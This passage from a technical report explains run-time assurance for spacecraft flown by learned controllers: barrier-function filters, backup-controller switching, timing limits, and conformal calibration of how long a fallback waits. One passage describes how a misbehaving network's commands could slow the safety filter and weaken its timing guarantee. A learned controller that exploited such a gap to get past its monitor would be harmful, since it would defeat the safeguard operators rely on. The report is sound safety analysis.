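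For one axis, the simple formula above gives the kernel. A real satellite has three axes that affect one another, and engineers can rarely write its kernel down. They usually settle for a smaller set they can prove invariant. This does not reduce safety, but the filter intervenes earlier than necessary.

### The barrier inequality and the nearest permitted command

To keep the satellite in the safe set, the filter has to stop h from falling below zero. In principle it only needs to act on the edge, by requiring that h does not decrease there. But the edge has no thickness, and a computer that checks ten times a second could jump straight over it. Engineers therefore use a condition that applies throughout the set and tightens gradually, called the barrier inequality:

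dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here the function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The inequality therefore lets h fall quickly deep inside the set but not at all on the edge. If there is always a command within the actuator limits that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function.

In the example, let u be the commanded acceleration towards the Sun, so that a negative u means braking, and let α(h) = kh. With the worst disturbance, dh/dt = −2w(a + u), and the inequality becomes

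u ≤ kh/(2w) − a

On the edge, h = 0 and the limit is u ≤ −a, which requires all the braking the wheels can deliver.

The smaller the constant k, the earlier and more gently the filter intervenes. Suppose the camera is 2° from the zone and closing at 2°/s, and the network commands a further 0.01 rad/s² towards the Sun. With k = 3 per second, the limit is +0.022 rad/s² and the command passes unchanged. With k = 1 per second, the limit is −0.019 rad/s², so the filter replaces the command with braking at about half strength.

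With three axes and several rules, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the network's, using the optimisation introduced at the start of the report. Torque enters the equations of motion linearly, so each barrier inequality is a linear limit on the command. This makes the problem a quadratic programme, a standard type that small solvers handle quickly. If only one limit, c·u ≤ b, stands in the way, the answer is

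u = u_des − ((c·u_des − b)/‖c‖²) c

For example, if the network outputs 0.03 on one axis and 0.02 on another, and the limit on their sum is 0.03, the filter subtracts 0.01 from each and sends 0.02 and 0.01, the permitted pair closest to the original command.

A function of the angle alone would not work as h, because the derivative of θ is −w, which contains no torque for the filter to limit. The usual remedy is to differentiate again. The filter first requires dθ/dt + kθ ≥ 0, or w ≤ kθ, a speed limit proportional to the remaining angle. It then uses kθ − w as the new barrier function. McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* to keep a simulated satellite's sensor at least 40° from the Sun.

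The method brings torque into the inequality but does not check that the wheels are strong enough, so the designer has to check that separately. A satellite that follows the limit w = kθ has to brake at a rate of kw. With k = 1, that is 0.035 rad/s² at 2°/s, just within the 0.038 available. At 2.5°/s it is 0.044, which the wheels cannot deliver.

### Switching to a backup controller

A barrier filter needs a formula for a large safe set. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) avoided this requirement in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*. They proved on the ground that a small set is safe, then had the onboard computer continually check whether the spacecraft could still return to it.

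The small set is called the terminal set. The team started with a simple feedback controller and an energy-like function V, which is zero when the spacecraft is at rest and pointing in the safest direction. It then looked for the largest γ such that, wherever V ≤ γ, the spacecraft obeys the pointing rule, the controller stays within its torque limits, and no permitted disturbance can push the state out of that region. To prove conditions like these, software tries to rewrite certain polynomials as sums of squares, since a sum of squares is never negative. Stronger feedback resists disturbances better but reaches the torque limits sooner.

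In operation, the filter repeats these steps ten times a second:

1. It predicts every state the spacecraft could reach if the current command continued for 0.6 seconds.
2. From there, it predicts every state the spacecraft could reach over the next 15 seconds under the backup controller.
3. It passes the command on if all the predicted states obey the rule and the final ones all lie inside the terminal set.
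4. Otherwise it applies the backup controller.

The predictions cover a range of states because the disturbance torque can take any value up to 0.02 N·m on each axis. The filter represents this range as a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each variable. It moves each lowest value forward in time using the disturbance and the values of the other variables that would lower it most, and each highest value using those that would raise it most. One simulation of the two corners formed by the lowest and highest values therefore covers every possible disturbance. The box includes some states the spacecraft could never reach, so the filter may intervene unnecessarily, but if the assumptions hold it will not miss a real danger.

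Abate and colleagues tested this at the Georgia Institute of Technology on a platform that floats on air bearings and turns with gas thrusters. A person with a joystick tried to steer the platform's laser into a ring, and the filter had to keep the beam at least 5° from the ring's centre. It did so throughout the published run of about a minute. Each update required 156 boxes and took about a millisecond on average. The filter took over 22.5 seconds into a run, and its prediction at that moment was that the backup controller would bring the platform into the terminal set within 11 seconds.

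The guarantee comes from the proof, since a minute of testing could not establish it by itself. The experiment shows that the calculation is fast enough for real hardware. Twelve motion-capture cameras helped track the platform, so its state estimate was probably better than a small satellite could manage in orbit.

The disturbance bound does not cover actuator faults. On two of the platform's axes, the torque limit was 0.5 N·m. If the thrusters delivered only half of a full command, the error would be 0.25 N·m, more than twelve times the disturbance the proof allows.

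### What the proof assumes

Both proofs hold whatever the learned controller commands, even outside its controller envelope, but only under the filter assumptions.

Suppose that, in the one-axis example, an engineer rounds the stopping angle of 0.92° up to a margin of 1°. That leaves only 0.08° to spare, and any one of the departures in the table would be enough to carry the camera into the zone.

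| Assumption | Value in the proof | Departure | Angle needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Inertia as modelled | 10% more inertia | 1.01° |
| Disturbance | At most 0.002 rad/s² | 0.006 rad/s² | 1.03° |
| Actuator strength | Full braking torque | Half the torque | 1.94° |
| Actuator direction | Torque acts as commanded | Torque reversed | Never stops |
| State estimate | Rate known exactly | True rate 0.1°/s higher | 1.01° |
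| Computation time | Braking starts at once | Starts 0.1 s late | 1.12° to 1.37° |
| Feasibility | No other rule limits braking | Another rule takes half the torque | 1.94° |

In the timing row, the lower figure is for a satellite that coasts during the delay, and the higher figure is for one whose network accelerates it towards the Sun throughout.

The 1° margin fails once the wheels lose more than about 8% of their torque. If they lose half, the camera crosses the boundary at about 1.4°/s. Smaller departures from the assumed values can also combine to exceed the margin. The satellite needs 0.96° to stop with 5% more inertia and 0.97° with a rate error of 0.05°/s, but 1.01° with both.

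A safer margin includes all the errors from the start. Let v be the highest true rate consistent with the measurement, e the largest attitude error, τ the longest delay and η the smallest share of braking torque that the wheels might deliver. Then

margin = e + vτ + ½(a + d)τ² + (v + (a + d)τ)² / (2(ηa − d))

With a rate error of 0.05°/s, an attitude error of 0.5°, a delay of 0.1 seconds and 80% torque, the margin is about 2.2°, more than twice the original 0.92°.

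These figures have to come from an analysis of the filter, not from the controller envelope. The illustrative envelope in the previous section allowed a delay of up to one second because we assumed tests had shown that the network could tolerate it. With a one-second delay, the formula gives about 9.5°. A filter designed for a delay of a tenth of a second could therefore fail while the network was still well inside its envelope.

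### Why a reversed actuator defeats braking

Most of the departures in the table require a larger margin, but no margin is large enough for a reversed actuator. Suppose the camera is 1° from the zone and closing at 2°/s when the fallback commands full braking. The torque acts in the wrong direction, so the camera speeds up and crosses the boundary 0.41 seconds later at 2.9°/s. If the fallback had done nothing, the camera would have crossed after 0.5 seconds at 2°/s.

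A wider margin makes the crossing faster, because the satellite has longer to accelerate. If braking begins 5° away, the satellite crosses at about 5.2°/s. A barrier filter fails in the same way. At the edge of the safe set, it commands u = −a and calculates that h will stop falling. With the sign reversed, dh/dt is −4aw in the worst case, and the filter keeps commanding full braking because h is still falling.

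The fallback needs either a way to find out which direction its actuators push, such as a brief test pulse, or a second set of actuators. InnoCube's fallback needs neither because it commands nothing, but drifting is not always safe for a satellite that has to avoid the Sun.

The learned controller may handle such a fault better than the fallback. The adaptive controller in Shojaei's simulations recovered from nearly all the sign faults in its training range, which is one argument for delaying the switch to the fallback.

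### When the rules conflict

A barrier filter also assumes that its optimisation always has a solution. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues requires that, for each barrier inequality separately, some available command satisfies it. But when there are several rules, a single command has to satisfy them all. If the Sun rule requires u ≤ −0.02 and a battery rule requires u ≥ 0.01, the wheels can satisfy either rule alone, but no command satisfies both.

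One remedy is to decide in advance which rule should give way. McQuinn and colleagues add a slack variable δ to the chosen rule, so that the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² + pδ², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ −δ

together with the other rules, which have no slack. The penalty p is enormous, 10¹² for example, so the filter only relaxes the rule when it has no alternative. For the AFRL pointing task, where the Sun can make the two limits incompatible, a designer would put the slack on the 30° pointing limit and keep the Sun limit strict.

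McQuinn's simulated satellite had limits on its Sun angle, antenna direction, temperature, battery charge, turning rates and wheel speeds. The team put the slack on the antenna rule because a satellite only needs to talk to the ground at certain times. In one run, the satellite broke that rule after about 1,100 seconds. When the team moved the slack to the Sun rule and repeated the run, the sensor pointed into the forbidden zone around the Sun after about 1,800 seconds. Choosing which rule gets the slack is therefore a mission decision that belongs in the requirements rather than in the solver's settings.

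Some conflicts remained even with the slack variable. The satellite kept all the strict rules in 98.32% of 5,000 simulated runs from random safe starting points. Of the 84 failures, 43 involved the Sun rule. Failures were more common when the wheels on two of the axes started near their speed limits and could absorb little more spin. The simulations assumed exact measurements and no disturbances, so the real failure rate could be higher.

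When the optimisation failed in this study, the filter passed the original command through unchanged. No primary controller was active in the 5,000 runs, so that command was effectively zero. With a learned controller, this design would send the network's unchecked command to the spacecraft whenever the filter could not find a safe one. A flight design needs a different default, such as the stored command sequence in Mehmood's variant of Simplex.

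Conflicts become harder to manage when several spacecraft work together. In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) simulated five small satellites inspecting a sixth. The satellites had to avoid collisions, slow down as they approached, stay within a kilometre and keep their sensors away from the Sun. They also had to avoid hitting anything for 500 seconds if their thrusters failed.

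Their collision rule uses the same stopping calculation, with distance in place of angle. A 12 kg satellite with 1 N of thrust can brake at 0.083 m/s². In the worst case, its natural orbital motion opposes the thrusters and reduces this to about 0.078 m/s², just as d reduces a.

The team compared two arrangements over the same 2,000 random starting points. In centralised filtering, one filter received the position and command of every satellite and set all the commands together. This satisfied every rule in every run. In decentralised filtering, each satellite had its own filter, which received the other satellites' positions but not their commands. This worked in 90.95% of runs and failed in the other 181.

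All the failures involved a rule that no satellite should face the Sun if it turned to look at another satellite. Each filter assumed that satellites could brake at full thrust to keep this rule, but some were already using part of their thrust to keep a different rule. When the team removed the Sun rule and repeated the runs, the decentralised filters had no failures either.

The collision rule for two moving satellites also assumes that both will brake. At a closing speed of 1 m/s, they need about 3.2 m to stop if both brake and 6.4 m if only one does. Each satellite's filter therefore depends on its neighbour's actuators and software, which could easily be left out of a specification for a single vehicle.

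The centralised result is encouraging but limited. If failures occurred independently with a probability of 0.15%, 2,000 runs would contain none about 5% of the time, so the true rate could plausibly be that high. These runs also had no primary controller pushing the spacecraft towards breaking the rules. The team tested an aggressive controller in only one example run for each arrangement. Both passed, but the decentralised version's weakness appeared only when the team tried many starting points.

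### Whether the computer can keep up

A filter also has to finish its calculation before the next command is due. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed a neural network and several filters on three commercial Nvidia boards and one radiation-tolerant processor, the Unibap iX10. They report that the network and filter together can produce a safe command in under 20 milliseconds.

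That figure gives typical times for the simplest version of the filter, which uses formulas worked out in advance. Other versions simulate a backup controller or predict the state one step ahead.

| Filter, tested alone | Typical time, Nvidia boards | Longest time, Nvidia boards | Typical time, iX10 | Longest time, iX10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas worked out in advance | 3–7 ms | 148 ms | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
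| Simulates a backup controller | 6–35 ms | 543 ms | 0.5–6 ms | 9 ms |
| Predicts one step ahead, nonlinear solver | 14–36 ms | 579 ms | 4–15 ms | 60 s (cutoff) |

The paper estimates that the inspection task needs an update every 100 milliseconds, and concludes that every version except the nonlinear one meets this limit. But the longest times for the other two versions on the Nvidia boards exceed it. Those times came from test states that might lie outside the safe set, whereas the paper discusses worst cases for those boards only from safe states. The 148-millisecond result was probably one of very few slow cases in a thousand, since the other times vary little. Even so, a late answer would do the most harm in a state near or beyond the edge of the safe set.

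The network can indirectly affect its own protection because the nonlinear filter's calculation time varies with the commands it receives. In one configuration on the iX10, starting from safe states, the longest calculation took 12 milliseconds with commands from a network that had a full set of inputs, 1.3 seconds with a network that had fewer inputs, and 17 seconds with random commands. The solver has less to do when the commands are already safe. A network that has left its envelope may issue worse commands, which could slow the filter when the spacecraft needs it. The safety proof does not depend on the network, but the network might affect whether the proof's timing assumption holds. Timing tests should therefore include random and deliberately hostile commands as well as the trained network's.

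The formula-based filter was much less sensitive, and Dunlap and colleagues recommend it over the nonlinear one. Long missions in harsher orbits may need radiation-hardened processors, but none of the four tested was radiation-hardened. A calculation could also take longer than the longest time observed in a test, so a flight computer needs a timer that cuts off a late calculation and applies a command that the filter has already checked.

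### Filters built from data

All these filters require a model of the vehicle. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, build one from data when the equations of motion are unknown. They use the term shield for the resulting filter, which they construct in four steps:

1. They collect records of a state, an action and the state that followed.
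2. They fit a model that predicts the next state and puts a bound on its own error. The model combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows in regions with little data.
3. They divide the possible states into a finite number of cells. For each cell and action, they calculate the lowest and highest probability of moving to every other cell, allowing for the model's error, random noise and the size of the cells.
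4. They remove every action whose worst-case probability of eventually breaking the safety rule is too high. The learned controller may choose freely among those that remain.

Suppose the permitted risk is 5%, and a cell has two actions, one with a risk between 1% and 4% and the other with a risk between 2% and 9%. The shield keeps the first and removes the second, even though the second action's true risk might be within the limit. If every action from a cell has a worst-case risk above 5%, the shield provides no guarantee there. A reviewer should therefore ask what share of the cells has a guarantee, and whether the spacecraft is likely to visit the others.

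The guarantee itself assumes that the records are independent samples from the same system, the noise has a known maximum, the controller chooses from a finite list of actions, and the designer supplies a limit on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be. The limit on noise is essential because the guarantee has no time limit. If arbitrarily large disturbances were possible, one would eventually push the vehicle out of any bounded region.

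Reed and Lahijanian point out that the data used to train the controller can also be used to build the shield. This is efficient, but it makes the shield less independent of the controller. If the data all came from inside the controller's envelope, the shield's model describes only how the vehicle behaved there.

The Gaussian process offers partial protection. If the satellite reaches a spin rate that the data never covered, the model's uncertainty rises and the shield becomes more conservative. But if a wheel loses half its torque at a spin rate the data did cover, the model's prediction is wrong and its uncertainty stays low, because it has plenty of data near that state, all collected before the dynamics changed.

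### Controllers that carry their own proof

A team can also avoid flying a learned policy. In a proof-carrying design, the controller comes with a mathematical proof that a separate program can check. A language model can suggest both the controller and the proof. The model stays on the ground, and the spacecraft flies only the simple control law that passed the check.

For one axis, the language model might suggest the familiar PD law. With pointing error φ, rate of turn ω and inertia J, the motion is

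J dω/dt = −k_p φ − k_d ω

and the proof might use the energy-like function

V = ½Jω² + ½k_p φ²

Differentiating V gives dV/dt = −k_d ω², which is never positive, so V, which measures the combined error and rate, can never grow. A checker can confirm this in a few lines of algebra, however many failed suggestions came before. Abate and colleagues' search for a terminal set has a similar structure, except that engineers propose the controller and optimisation software looks for the proof.

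This approach has no neural network on board, so it does not need to assume that one stays inside its operating envelope. The proof above still assumes exact measurements, no disturbances and a wheel that delivers whatever torque the control law commands. If the wheel delivers only half that torque, V can sometimes rise and this proof fails, although the satellite still settles and a slightly different V would prove it. If the wheel is reversed, the satellite is unstable.

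Like any certificate, the proof covers only the property as written. The checker can verify the algebra, but engineers have to read the theorem and its assumptions themselves.

The main drawback is performance, because a controller simple enough to verify with a proof may be slower than a learned one or unable to adapt to faults. If a mission needs that speed or adaptability, the proven controller can still serve as the fallback for a learned one.

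## Setting how long the fallback should wait

A mission that needs a learned controller's ability to adapt to faults, and keeps a proven control law as the fallback, must define when the fallback takes over. Switching at the first breach of a limit is often too early, because the learned controller has to move the spacecraft to find out what is wrong, and those movements can look just like a loss of control.

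### Why adapting looks like failing

Suppose a satellite's camera is 5° from its target when a fault reverses the direction of its wheel. The network has no information about the fault and commands an acceleration of 0.01 rad/s² towards the target, so the satellite accelerates away from it.

Say the network takes three seconds to infer the reversal from its commands and the resulting motion. By then the error has grown to 7.6° and the satellite is turning the wrong way at 1.7°/s. The network now reverses its commands and stops the turn in another three seconds, when the error peaks at 10.2°. It then takes a little over eight seconds to bring the camera back to the target, so the whole recovery takes about 14 seconds.

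A monitor that trips when the error reaches 8° would trip 3.3 seconds after the fault, about a quarter of a second after the network began correcting its mistake. If the monitor is latched, the network can't finish the correction. Raising the limit to 11° would allow this recovery, but a turn that started 7° from the target would still trip the monitor.

The fallback may then do worse than the network. A PD law that assumes the wheel is healthy would keep pushing the satellite away from the target. The mistake can also last a long time. Hobbs and colleagues note that some latched designs return control only after a system reset, such as a computer reset that a human operator supervises. A signal takes over an hour to travel to a probe at Jupiter and back.

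An unlatched monitor is only a partial remedy. It returns control to the network once the error falls below 8° again, which may never happen if the fallback cannot handle the fault. Switching back and forth could also disrupt the network, because its record of recent commands would include some it did not issue.

Shojaei reports this problem in the AMPLE-GNC simulations, where a latching safe-hold shield could suppress even a capable controller. (In safe hold, a spacecraft suspends its mission and keeps a safe attitude.) Shojaei's solution is a recovery deadline, which limits how long the controller may try to recover.

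### How the deadline works

An arrangement of this kind can follow four rules:

1. When the monitor detects a breach, it starts a clock and leaves the learned controller in command.
2. If the spacecraft returns within its limits and stays there, the monitor resets the clock.
3. If the clock reaches the deadline first, the fallback takes over and keeps control.
4. If the spacecraft reaches the hard limit at any point, the fallback takes over at once, whatever the clock reads.

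Shojaei calibrates the deadline with split conformal prediction and calls the result a certificate. In simulation, with this deadline and a shield that allows time for adaptation before engaging, the controller stayed "94.5% autonomous", and the shield still caught the cases where the controller did not recover.

That figure is encouraging, but the abstract does not define what the percentage measures. If it is the share of faulty runs in which the network kept command, the fallback took over in the other 5.5%. A perfect shield would have taken over only in the runs that could not recover, which were 2.2% of runs with sign faults and 5.6% of runs with gain faults. The shield would then be close to ideal for gain faults but would intervene more than twice as often as necessary for sign faults. If the percentage is a share of time, a single permanent takeover could count for more than many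 brief ones. The abstract gives no matching figure for the latching shield, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Autonomy and safety figures need to be reported together. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for several types of robot, requires teams to report both the collision rate and how often the fallback acts, on the grounds that a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is of no use.

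The rest of Shojaei's shield enforces nine rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually hold. A program called Kind 2 has checked that the shield's predictor is sound. This check is a mathematical proof about a model, whereas the deadline is a statistical claim that a network will recover in time in all but a stated share of cases.

### Calibrating the deadline

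The method is called "split" because the team keeps the calibration runs separate from the training runs. The team proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the network's weights, the definition of recovery and the event that starts the clock.
2. Simulate n new runs, with faults drawn at random from a stated distribution, and record how long each recovery takes.
3. Sort the times from shortest to longest.
4. Choose α, the acceptable probability that a new run will miss the deadline.
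5. Let k be the smallest whole number that is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), and use the kth time in the sorted list as the deadline.

With 199 runs and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 200 × 0.95 = 190. The deadline is therefore the 190th shortest recovery time, and nine other calibration runs took at least that long.

Recovery time has to be measured from something the spacecraft can observe, such as the monitor's first breach, because a spacecraft, unlike a simulator, has no record of when the fault began. In the reversed-wheel example, this makes the recovery time about 11 seconds instead of 14. To count as recovered, the satellite should also have to stay on target for a while, as InnoCube's 15-second rule required. Otherwise a tumbling satellite would count as recovered each time its camera swept past the target.

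The guarantee is that a new run will meet the deadline with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, so nothing about the times marks out the new run as special. The proof only involves counting ranks:

- Put the new run's time together with the n calibration times and rank all n + 1 of them. Assume for now that there are no ties.
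- Because the runs are exchangeable, the new run is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The probability that its rank is k or lower is therefore k/(n + 1).
- If its rank is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration runs were faster. The kth calibration time is then longer than the new run's time, and the new run meets the deadline.
- If its rank is above k, at least k calibration runs were faster, and the new run misses the deadline.

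Therefore

P(new run meets the deadline) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

because k was chosen to be at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only raise this probability, since a run that exactly equals the deadline meets it. With 199 runs the coverage is 190/200, or exactly 95% if there are no ties.

The "+ 1" accounts for the new run and matters most in small samples. With 20 runs, the correct choice is the 20th time. An engineer might take the 19th because 19 is 95% of 20, but the coverage would be only 19/21, or about 90.5%. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than n, so no observed time is long enough to support a 95% claim.

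The proof does not depend on how the network works or on the shape of the distribution of recovery times. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) treats exchangeability as the only distributional condition behind the coverage guarantee. The guarantee therefore depends on how the team obtained its calibration runs. Runs that the network saw in training are not exchangeable with new ones, and neither are runs that an engineer picked for being interesting. If the team retrains the network, it needs a new deadline. A second fault on the same spacecraft may also differ from the calibration runs, because the vehicle is already damaged.

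A deadline has no effect on a run until it expires, so the team can simulate each recovery to the end and choose the deadline afterwards. By contrast, changing a safety filter's threshold can change the whole trajectory and so invalidate the data used to set it. The hard limit has to be active in the recovery simulations. A run that reaches it before recovering counts as not recovered, because the fallback would have taken over.

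Calibrated thresholds can perform much worse in use than in calibration. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It set one monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of cases on validation data, but the actual rate averaged 26.5%. That monitor was not a recovery deadline, though the result shows that a threshold can miss its target by a wide margin even in a controlled study.

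### Runs that never recover

Some calibration runs have no recovery time because the controller never recovers. The simplest honest way to handle these runs is to give them an infinite recovery time, which puts them last in the list. The proof still holds because it uses only the order of the times.

With 199 runs and α = 0.05, the deadline is the 190th shortest recovery time, so at most nine runs can fail to recover. If ten runs never recover, the 190th time is infinite, and no finite deadline has the required guarantee. A controller that recovers from 94.4% of faults, as Shojaei's did with gain faults, would be expected to fail to recover in about eleven of the 199 runs.

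About 32% of calibration sets from such a controller would contain nine or fewer runs that never recover, and so give the team a finite deadline. That deadline falls short of 95% coverage, because the controller recovers in only 94.4% of runs however long the fallback waits. The 95% guarantee still holds on average over all possible calibration sets, because the other 68% give an infinite deadline, which every run trivially meets. A team that repeats the simulations until it gets a finite deadline would therefore be wrong to claim 95% coverage.

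Running more simulations would make a finite deadline less likely for this controller. With 999 runs, the deadline is finite only if at most 49 runs never recover, but the expected number is 56, so the chance of a finite deadline falls to about one in five. Raising α makes a finite deadline more likely. At α = 0.10, the deadline for 199 runs is the 180th time, which is finite if at most 19 runs never recover, as will almost always be the case with this controller. For sign faults, where 97.8% of runs recovered, even α = 0.05 would nearly always give a finite deadline.

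A team can also drop the failures and calibrate only on runs that recovered. If 188 of the 199 runs recovered, k is the smallest whole number that is at least 189 × 0.95, or 180, and the deadline is always finite. But the claim is now weaker:

| Calibration runs | Claim at α = 0.05 | Share of all gain-fault runs that meet the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | At least 95% of faults end in recovery by the deadline | At least 95%, if a valid finite deadline exists |
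| Recovered runs only | Of the faults that would end in recovery, at least 95% do so by the deadline | About 90% (0.944 × 0.95) |

The second claim reasonably answers how long the fallback should wait for a controller that is going to succeed. But when a fault occurs, nobody knows whether it is recoverable. The team should state the overall recovery rate next to the deadline, or readers may mistake 95% for the chance that the learned controller handles a fault.

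Dropping the failures also makes the deadline depend on how long each simulation runs. A recovery that would take 400 seconds counts as a slow success in a 600-second simulation, but in a 300-second simulation it counts as a failure and is dropped, which shortens the deadline. If the failures are kept, simulation length doesn't affect the deadline as long as the simulations run past it.

Shojaei's abstract omits which runs went into the calibration, how many there were, and what α was. The reported recovery rates narrow the possibilities a little. With 199 runs and α = 0.05, counting the failures would usually leave no finite deadline if every run had a gain fault. An equal mix of sign and gain faults, with an overall recovery rate of 96.1%, would give a finite deadline about three times in four. The autonomy figure would fit either calibration on all runs at α = 0.05 or calibration on recovered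 runs with a much smaller α. A reviewer should ask for all three details, because the same deadline in seconds could support a claim about all runs or only about those that recover.

### What keeps the spacecraft safe in the meantime

Coverage governs only how long the learned controller keeps command, not where the spacecraft goes in that time. A satellite turning at 2°/s covers 120° in a minute, so it could sweep a camera across the Sun and still recover before a 60-second deadline. The calibration would count this run as a success.

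Safety depends on the hard limit, which comes from the filter assumptions and the fallback's stopping ability, as in the previous section. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) builds a framework for robots on this idea. The safety guarantee comes from a certified recovery mode and lasts as long as a certified switch to that mode is still possible. Only the recovery mode needs an accurate model, and the main controller can behave freely while that switch remains possible.

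If the hard limit is valid, a badly calibrated deadline wastes time or interrupts a good recovery, but it does not make the spacecraft unsafe. But the limit must be valid for the damaged spacecraft, because a fault that makes the network adapt may also weaken the fallback. In the earlier Sun example, losing half the wheel torque more than doubled the stopping angle. The team has to calculate the hard limit for the worst fault the fallback is supposed to handle, and treat reversed actuators separately, since no margin covers them.

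This calculation is needed even if 95% of runs meet the deadline, because that percentage does not provide the disturbance bound that the guarantee needs. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) makes a similar point about the backup controller that Abate and colleagues tested. An estimator's covariance, which is its own measure of uncertainty, does not provide the bound either.

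A spacecraft team should also verify the fallback over a wider range of states than the learned controller's operating envelope. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, the first fallback is a braking manoeuvre that engineers verify in advance for every state in the operating envelope. If that envelope is the same as the learned controller's, the evidence for both the fallback and the controller stops applying when the system leaves it.

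Because the fallback is simple, engineers may be able to prove how quickly it works. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) identifies two properties to prove and automates the proofs. Time-bounded recoverability means that once the safety mode takes over, it returns the system to a lower level of risk within a stated time. Sampling-time adequacy means that the monitor checks often enough to catch danger in time. For example, if the monitor checks once a second, a satellite turning at 2°/s moves 2° between checks, more than twice its stopping angle. The hard limit needs to allow for that movement.

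The supervisor also has options between waiting and taking over. For a spacecraft approaching a target, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* recommends that the supervisor slow the approach or take another observation as the remaining margin shrinks, while recovery is still possible. An attitude controller could have a lower limit on rotation speed while the fallback waits. Stopping angle grows with the square of the speed, so cutting 2°/s to 0.5°/s reduces it to a sixteenth. But gentler movements also give the network less information about the fault and may slow its recovery, so the calibration runs should include the lower speed limit.

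### Choosing α from costs

A small α sets a long deadline, which gives the learned controller more time to recover. If the controller cannot recover from the fault, however, the spacecraft spends longer out of control, using power, building up momentum in its reaction wheels and perhaps drifting towards the hard limit. Raising α brings the fallback in sooner but interrupts more recoveries that would have succeeded, and an unnecessary takeover can lose a day of observations or cause a missed manoeuvre.

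In this hypothetical example, an unnecessary takeover is as bad as 100 seconds of waiting. Of the pilot runs, 80% recover within 20 seconds, 90% within 30, 94% within 45, 96% within 60 and 97% within 90. Another 1% recover later, and 2% never do.

| Change to the deadline | Extra runs that recover | Saving per run | Extra waiting per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s to 30 s | 10% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 30 s to 45 s | 4% | 4 | 1.2 |
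| 45 s to 60 s | 2% | 2 | 0.75 |
| 60 s to 90 s | 1% | 1 | 1.05 |

The waiting column counts only runs that have not yet recovered. About 3.5% of runs are still waiting between 60 and 90 seconds, so extending the deadline by those 30 seconds adds an average of 1.05 seconds per run. The first three extensions are worthwhile and the last is not, so the best of these deadlines is 60 seconds. Since 4% of runs miss it, α is 0.04. If an unnecessary takeover were as bad as 300 seconds of waiting, the 90-second deadline would be better and α would be 0.03.

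The underlying rule is to keep waiting while

chance of recovery in the next second > (cost of one second's wait) ÷ (cost of an unnecessary takeover)

where the chance applies to a run that has not yet recovered. In the example, this chance is about 2.7% per second between 45 and 60 seconds, and just under 1% between 60 and 90. The team should still compare all the candidate deadlines instead of stopping at the first extension that does not pay. *RESCUE* found that a robot's ability to recover need not change steadily in one direction as a task goes on, and a spacecraft network could have a second group of slow but reliable recoveries.

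Comparing the losses from failures with those from running in fallback can also show that a takeover is not worth making. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulated a system that handled 2,000 tasks in a row and became less reliable halfway through. When its monitor raised an alarm, a fallback that failed in 1% of tasks took over. In one version, the system's failure rate rose from 2% to 8%. The monitor reduced the average number of failures from 100.2 to 84.1, but the overall result was worse than without it if each task in fallback was counted as more than about 7% of a failure. This threshold is expected, because after the rise the fallback avoids an average of 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07 failures per task.

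A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee that intervening helps. One monitor in *RESCUE* had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, yet stopping and resetting the robot when it raised an alarm still did more harm than good overall. Timing was part of the problem. Each monitor in the study raised its alarm after the robot's last recoverable moment in over half of the cases where the two times could be compared. For a spacecraft, the equivalent check is how close it is to the hard limit when the deadline expires.

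The team should choose α before it sees the calibration results. If it tries several values and picks the most convenient deadline, the proof no longer applies. Pilot runs can supply the recovery curve for the cost comparison, and fresh runs can then set the deadline.

Zwart recommends using a third, independent set of runs to measure how the finished rule behaves. Two systems with the same coverage can behave very differently. Suppose two controllers both miss their deadlines in 5% of runs, but the first would never have recovered in those runs, while the second needed only a few more seconds. The fallback is necessary for the first controller and interrupts the second needlessly. Auditing separate runs simulated past the deadline would reveal this difference.

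### How many runs to use

The 95% in the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. The team has only one set, which may contain unusually quick recoveries and so make the deadline too short.

If the runs are independent and there are no ties, the true coverage of a deadline follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank proof, and the distribution narrows as n grows. For 199 runs it is Beta(190, 10), so about 46% of calibration sets give a deadline whose true coverage is below 95%.

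A team can ask for a stronger guarantee, such as a 95% chance that the specific deadline it uses in flight has at least 95% coverage. Zwart's procedure uses the Beta distribution to find the lowest rank that meets this kind of guarantee. The table applies both approaches to different numbers of runs.

| Runs | Rank for 95% coverage on average | Range of true coverage in 90% of calibration sets | Rank for at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence |
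|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 85% to 99.7% | None |
| 99 | 95 | 91% to 98% | 98 |
| 199 | 190 | 92% to 97% | 195 |
| 999 | 950 | 94% to 96% | 961 |

At least 59 runs are needed to set a deadline that covers at least 95% of recoveries with 95% confidence. With 59 runs, the deadline is the longest recovery time among them. It would be too short only if all 59 fell within the fastest 95% of recoveries, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

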